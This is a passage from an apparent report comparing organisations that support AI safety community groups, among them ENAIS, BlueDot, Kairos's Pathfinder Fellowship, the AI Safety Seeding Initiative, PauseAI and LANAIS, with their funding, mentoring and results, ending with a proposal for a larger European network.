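AIS Collab Germany gives the only estimate of total effort, roughly 9 to 10 hours of organising for each person who finished, or around 360 hours for the 38 finishers of summer 2024. This is not very encouraging, because other introductory programmes take a similar amount of time. A joint course could still be worthwhile if the central team does the work that local volunteers most dislike, and the organising time per person may have fallen as the rounds grew. Asking each participating organiser how long their last independent course took would require very little effort and would greatly help to show whether joint courses save time.

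### What groups can take from BlueDot

BlueDot has largely followed Jones's advice. Landes (2026) set out the terms in February in *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)*. A group may use and adapt the curricula, exercises, sample answers and discussion documents without asking, as long as it credits BlueDot and advertises the course under its own name. It can issue its own certificates for a course that follows the curriculum, but not certificates for "the BlueDot course". BlueDot also offers session plans and materials for training facilitators, but will not run the training.

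Almost all of BlueDot's software is also open, but BlueDot doesn't provide hosting or technical support, so the software is of little use to a group without a programmer who enjoys such work. Jones had pointed out that a student group can do a lot with a shared document and a few online forms.

A local hub can also propose an official cohort, and BlueDot pays the facilitator its normal rate. The facilitator must have led a course for BlueDot before or know the field deeply, and every participant must pass the standard application review. If too few people from the area pass, the cohort doesn't go ahead. Accepted participants get a certificate, career support and access to BlueDot's Slack.

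A group that wants its own readings and has someone to handle administration is probably better off with BlueDot's free materials or with the Atlas, whose team offers co-branded certificates and help designing a curriculum. AI Safety Collab was more useful to a group with a few willing facilitators but no administrator. Effective altruism courses divide the work in the same way, with Scaling Altruism managing applications and scheduling groups for local communities.

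### The Better Futures Fellowship

In summer 2026 the programme offered the Better Futures Fellowship, a free remote course for people who already knew the field. It ran from 31 August to 1 November, three weeks later than first planned. The course is based on the idea that if humanity survives but achieves only a small fraction of what it could, improving that future may matter as much as making survival more likely. It draws on research by William MacAskill and colleagues at the Forethought Institute, who gave feedback on the curriculum but do not run the fellowship.

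Groups of four to eight fellows met with a facilitator for two hours a week over five weeks. They prepared with about an hour of reading and a written exercise. Topics included what a good future would look like and who might end up controlling very powerful AI. Each fellow then spent five to ten hours a week for four weeks on a project, such as a critique or a plan for field-building. Lili and colleagues wanted every fellow to publish something, but also counted it as a success if a fellow made a reasoned decision that the work was not for them.

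When ENAIS opened applications, it said the fellowship was "not an introductory AI-safety course" and expected applicants to have relevant background. It offered an interest form for local organisers but did not say what they would do. The fellowship could be a next step for a group's most committed members, but it doesn't help an organiser who needs a first course for new students. ENAIS had already run a more advanced AI policy course, Deep Dive, in summer 2025, but it was still running introductory rounds then.

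It is uncertain whether ENAIS still runs these introductory courses. The last round with a dated announcement was the winter one, which ended on 1 March 2026. By late April, ENAIS had not posted a call for another on the forum, and the fellowship took place at the time of year when the summer rounds had run in 2024 and 2025. The programme's 2026 page has applications only for the fellowship. AI Safety Atlas still lists an AI Safety Collab course as active, but the entry is probably out of date because it describes the 2025 format of eight weeks plus a project.

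ENAIS has not announced an end to the introductory courses either. It published the last winter call on 19 December, barely five weeks before the start, and could publish one for early 2027 just as late. A group that needs a course in January would be unwise to wait for that call.

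## How other organisations support groups

ENAIS has had little money to offer organisers. Kairos, a non-profit that funds and mentors student organisers worldwide, has much more, and is the most useful comparison. Other organisations look for founders, equip campaign groups or connect people in another region.

### Kairos and the Pathfinder Fellowship

Kairos began as a project inside the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports EA groups and had also started mentoring organisers of AI safety groups. In *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support*, Covarrubias (2023) argued that AI safety groups needed specialised help, because they have to teach technical skills and communicate differently from EA groups. He also wanted a separate name, to reach people outside EA. CEA advertised for a co-founder to join him, and Kairos opened in mid-2024. Kairos still puts university groups first,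 as he planned.

A year later, Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, closed its programme for university groups and handed most of the AI safety part to Kairos. It preferred to have others run its small grants and thought organisers did better with more active support than it had given them. On 22 July 2025, *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) announced a fellowship that combined this funding with the mentoring Kairos already offered.

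An applicant must help lead a university AI safety group or plan to found one, and city groups don't qualify. Applicants must also know enough to explain the main risks to a beginner. The group can work on technical safety, policy, security or the welfare of AI systems. Topaz invited applications from anywhere in the world. For the autumn 2026 round, Kairos' *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!* asked each organiser to apply separately, even if several ran the same group. The form took about an hour and included recorded answers to two short questions. Applications closed on 28 July, and the round began on 7 August.

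Under its 2025 terms, Kairos gave each group an initial 500 dollars. Fellows then drafted a longer budget with their mentor's help, for expenses such as meals, room bookings and publicity. Graduate students could also request a stipend for their time. Groups without a legal entity got a payment card with a spending limit through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity, so that students didn't have to take the group's money into a personal bank account and explain it to the tax office. Experienced organisers could skip the mentoring and apply at any time of year for a Pathfinder Support Grant, which covers a group's general budget or a single project such as a hackathon.

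The mentors have usually run a university group themselves for at least a year. In 2025, Kairos' *Apply as a Mentor* asked them to hold three weekly one-hour calls with their fellow, then to meet monthly or every two months. They also had a half-hour call with Kairos staff about once a month. Kairos paid $100 for the first three calls and another $300 for continuing through the semester. The pay is modest, but it makes the mentor answerable to somebody, whereas ENAIS's advice calls depended on one busy director.

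### How far Kairos has grown

In autumn 2025, Kairos had 65 Pathfinder fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries. According to Kairos (2026), it was supporting more than 100 organisers a semester by the second half of 2026, up from 15 when it began. It had raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work across all its programmes. Its staff had grown from three in January to 12, and it wanted 18 by the end of the year.

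The number of groups is less clear. In its autumn 2025 job advert, Kairos credited Pathfinder with helping the worldwide network of university groups grow from a few dozen to nearly 100. Kairos' advert for a *Head of Groups*, which closed on 25 September 2026, uses almost the same words. Either Kairos reused an old sentence or it was supporting more organisers at roughly the same number of groups.

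The 2025 advert mentions more than 1.4 million dollars in grants, and the 2026 advert mentions 9.5 million for the next two years. Split evenly among 100 groups, the 9.5 million would come to about 47,500 dollars per group each year, roughly what ENAIS offered its part-time director for a year's work. The real average will probably be lower, since Kairos plans to start more groups.

Kairos has found around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after one of its programmes. An AI agent searched for what former participants were doing, and staff checked each case by hand. Kairos calls the count conservative and thinks its programmes were the main route into the field for a very large fraction of the 80. That is possible, but people who win places on selective programmes are also the most likely to find such jobs anyway. The count also includes participants in SPAR,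 Kairos's much larger research mentoring programme, so it's unclear how many of the 80 ever ran a student group.

Coefficient Giving funds groups partly because of evidence that they influence careers. Asya's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. A quarter of them listed a university group among the four biggest influences on their career, more than listed any other influence. The survey is decent evidence that groups matter to people who end up in the field, but it doesn't measure how many members lost interest, and some of the groups were EA groups rather than AI safety groups.

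European students take part in Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship*, whose site has testimonials from organisers at Oxford, Durham and Turin. The Durham organiser valued personal feedback on each new project over several weeks, from the first idea to the evaluation. A newsletter or a 25-minute group call can't provide that.

### The Resource Center

The guide for groups that ENAIS linked to in its newsletters also belongs to Kairos. Kairos' *AI Safety Groups Resource Center* has articles on the basics, strategy and logistics of running a group. A list of careers and opportunities ranges from introductory reading through courses and internships to full-time jobs. Green dots mark the ones Kairos would recommend to most people or whose organisers it trusts.

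Much of the centre's early material came from Nikola Jurković of Harvard's AI safety student group, who let others adapt his articles. CEA hosted an earlier version and called it a work in progress. Covarrubias had expected that one person working about a third of their time would put together a basic version in two months, largely by collecting existing material. Kairos still offered fellows access to the centre in July 2026, according to the terms reposted in *Pathfinder Fellowship 2026 for Students* (Ogar, 2026). The centre now has dozens of articles. Adam Jones of BlueDot would probably have advised against writing so many, but a mentor can at least point a new organiser to the one they need.

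### Looking for founders

The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which started in July 2026 with money from Kairos, seeks out potential founders, whereas ENAIS advertised for founders and waited for them to fill in a form. The initiative's organisers believe that many students could run a good group but have never thought of it, don't know what help exists, or are put off by the work. They say that only 37 of the top 100 universities in the United States have an AI safety group.

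The team has a list of 36 priority universities and colleges, including Duke and Grinnell. It asks people to refer any capable student interested in AI safety, even if the chance of success is low. Students who aren't interested can still pass the message on to friends or post it on campus mailing lists. A possible founder then books a 20-minute call, which requires no preparation.

The team thinks the time commitment and having to speak in public as the campus's "AI safety person" deter students most. It therefore plans to offer strategic advice and to lend groups experienced organisers, who would do some of the early work.

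This approach would probably have been less useful in Brussels, where ENAIS needed a senior director rather than a student with a little spare time. The initiative covers only the United States for now because the team is small and knows American campuses best. The team told a reader who asked about this that it was moving towards working globally and would pass on leads from other countries in the meantime. The initiative has not yet published any results.

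### PauseAI's national groups

PauseAI supports groups that campaign. Its national groups, most of them run by volunteers, lobby politicians, talk to journalists and hold protests. PauseAI's global organisation handles newsletter sign-ups and the Discord server, and inducts new volunteers. It also provides flyers and posters, coaching, and an email address for each country. A new group can copy the main website's code and translate the site. For a launch event, PauseAI suggests renting a good venue a few months ahead and inviting journalists, and it reimburses the costs.

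National groups can also apply for "microgrants", though PauseAI encourages them to raise their own money too. An undated PauseAI roadmap puts the microgrant total at more than 40,000 euros, and the organisation then had about 90,000 euros in the bank. The central team has since been short of money. A commenter on a later fundraising appeal asked how PauseAI was telling chapter organisers that its funds would last only until October.

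In return, groups must follow PauseAI's strategy, adapted to their own country, and the global team monitors whether they do. ENAIS had no similar requirement. PauseAI also tells its groups to lobby directly, whereas ENAIS's planned Brussels group would not have requested meetings at the European Parliament. An organiser who wants to campaign would get more practical help from PauseAI than from ENAIS, but one who wants to run courses for undecided students would have little use for most of what PauseAI offers.

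### The Latin American network

The Latin American Network for AI Safety (LANAIS) took ENAIS as its model. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) described the new network as "inspired by the European network" in its invitation to the *LANAIS Launch Event*, which 64 people attended on Zoom on 28 June 2025. LANAIS gave much the same reasons for existing as ENAIS had two years earlier, namely that people in the region were isolated and underfunded. It started with a directory much like ENAIS's. The LANAIS site lists nine board members from Chile, Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Ecuador, and two ordinary members in Mexico.

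There is little sign of what the network has done since. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a detailed 2026 survey of the region, discusses the Buenos Aires hub at length and names Eitan Sprejer, a co-founder of the hub and LANAIS board member, but does not mention LANAIS itself. The survey also describes two of the region's best-known training programmes as closed and says that most of the money comes from a few foreign funders, problems that a directory can do little to solve.

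The table sets these organisations beside ENAIS.

| | ENAIS | Kairos (Pathfinder) | AI Safety Seeding Initiative | PauseAI | LANAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups served | City and national groups; university groups through joint courses | University groups | Universities without a group | National and local campaign groups | Individuals and organisers |
| Region | Europe; some course groups elsewhere | Worldwide | United States at first | Worldwide | Latin America |
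| Money | Leads and help with applications | Group budgets, some stipends | None of its own; steers founders to Pathfinder | Microgrants | No grants announced |
| Mentoring | Advice calls, last advertised in 2025 | Paid mentor for a semester | Advice for founders | Coaching | No scheme announced |
| Shared operations | Course administration | Payment cards | Experienced organisers on loan (planned) | Sign-ups, Discord, websites, publicity | Directory |
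| Published results | Course numbers and some completion rates | Fellows, grants and about 80 jobs across all programmes | None yet | Total of microgrants | Launch attendance |

ENAIS is the only one of the five organisations that runs courses on behalf of groups. It is also the only one with published completion rates, though these are patchy.

### Who helps city and national groups in Europe?

City groups can apply for money from Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, which has no closing date and covers regular meetups for people in one place or profession. One of its hypothetical examples is a weekly group in London for mid-career professionals. Individuals and organisations can apply for part-time or full-time projects, and most get an answer within three months. University groups have to apply elsewhere. The programme doesn't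 provide a mentor, so a volunteer who has never written a budget would have to find help with the application.

Some national organisations have begun to support the groups around them. Safe AI Germany (SAIGE) started in January 2026 and promised "basic infrastructure support for local groups" from the outset. It also runs an incubator for people in cities without a group. For the spring 2026 round, SAIGE received 69 applications for 22 mentoring places, which were for people entering the field rather than for organisers. A supporter writing on Manifund, a site where donors fund small projects, described SAIGE as entirely self-funded and volunteer-run after its first two months. By the summer, SAIGE was preparing its *2026 European Frontier AI Safety Day*, with around 230 people expected.

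Kairos might eventually reach some of these groups. It wants to pay regional organisers to look after several groups each. A full-time organiser in Germany, for example, would surely get to know the city groups there. But Kairos has not named any regions, and it describes this work as support for universities.

European city and national groups can approach at least one funder directly, but no organisation publicly offers them both a budget and a mentor through one application, as Pathfinder does for students. ENAIS came closest with its help for founders, but it is unclear whether this help continues.

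### The case for a larger European body

MariusWenk, an organiser in Zurich, has argued that Europe needs something much bigger than ENAIS. In a proposal drafted around mid-2025, he wrote that people working on AI safety outside the main hubs around Berkeley and London were too scattered. He wanted AI safety to have its own equivalent of CEA or the Good Food Institute, which supports work on alternatives to meat. He also thought the field relied too much on EA conferences and groups, which are hard to advertise to people outside that movement.

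His plan starts with local groups, because people stay involved when they meet regularly and speak the same language. A local group is also a cheap way for organisers to find out whether anyone will come before they spend money on a national body.

National organisations matter most in his plan. They can do outreach in the national language, connect members with employers, and work with ministries and universities on a scale that volunteers in one city can't. He gave examples of how they grow. A few volunteers started AI Safety Bulgaria in 2024 with courses for the whole country and only later built up meetings in Sofia. EA Switzerland grew out of a group in Geneva. In France, students at four related universities worked nationally from the start, and their organisation later produced CeSIA, a national centre for AI safety.

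An international body would come last. It would share resources, coordinate the national organisations and, above all, distribute money. MariusWenk thought that CEA works partly because it can fund groups and so start them where they would do the most good. The Good Food Institute funds groups cheaply, giving each student group a basic 1,000 dollars a year. He expected strong national organisations to coordinate among themselves anyway, so the international body would be most useful in countries without a strong national organisation.

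He was glad that ENAIS existed and thought it did good work. He thought it was most likely limited by having too little money and by the national organisations beneath it not yet being strong enough. The unfunded director posts in Brussels and the Netherlands fit this view fairly well.

The first steps he suggested differ less from what ENAIS had already done. One national organisation would hold and publicise monthly calls with its neighbours, invite other groups, and eventually appoint a coordinator. ENAIS had already held monthly calls, but these had not led to a budget for grants. He suggested that one national organisation, or several together, could apply for such a budget, but he did not name a funder or an amount.

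One commenter replied that Kairos was the closest thing to a CEA for AI safety, but that it had chosen to focus on student groups. This describes the gap fairly, and Kairos's 50 million dollars have since widened it. A funder could fill it by paying Kairos to take on city groups, funding ENAIS properly or creating a new body. The first two options would avoid adding another organisation, but Kairos would have to learn to support working professionals, and ENAIS would have to show that it can manage grants.

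Another commenter questioned running the network at first under a national organisation's name, because people might find the name misleading and the network might attract less support. MariusWenk agreed that this could happen, but thought that starting an international network from nothing would be very hard. As a compromise, he suggested that the network take a new name and use the contacts and resources of the national organisation that started it.
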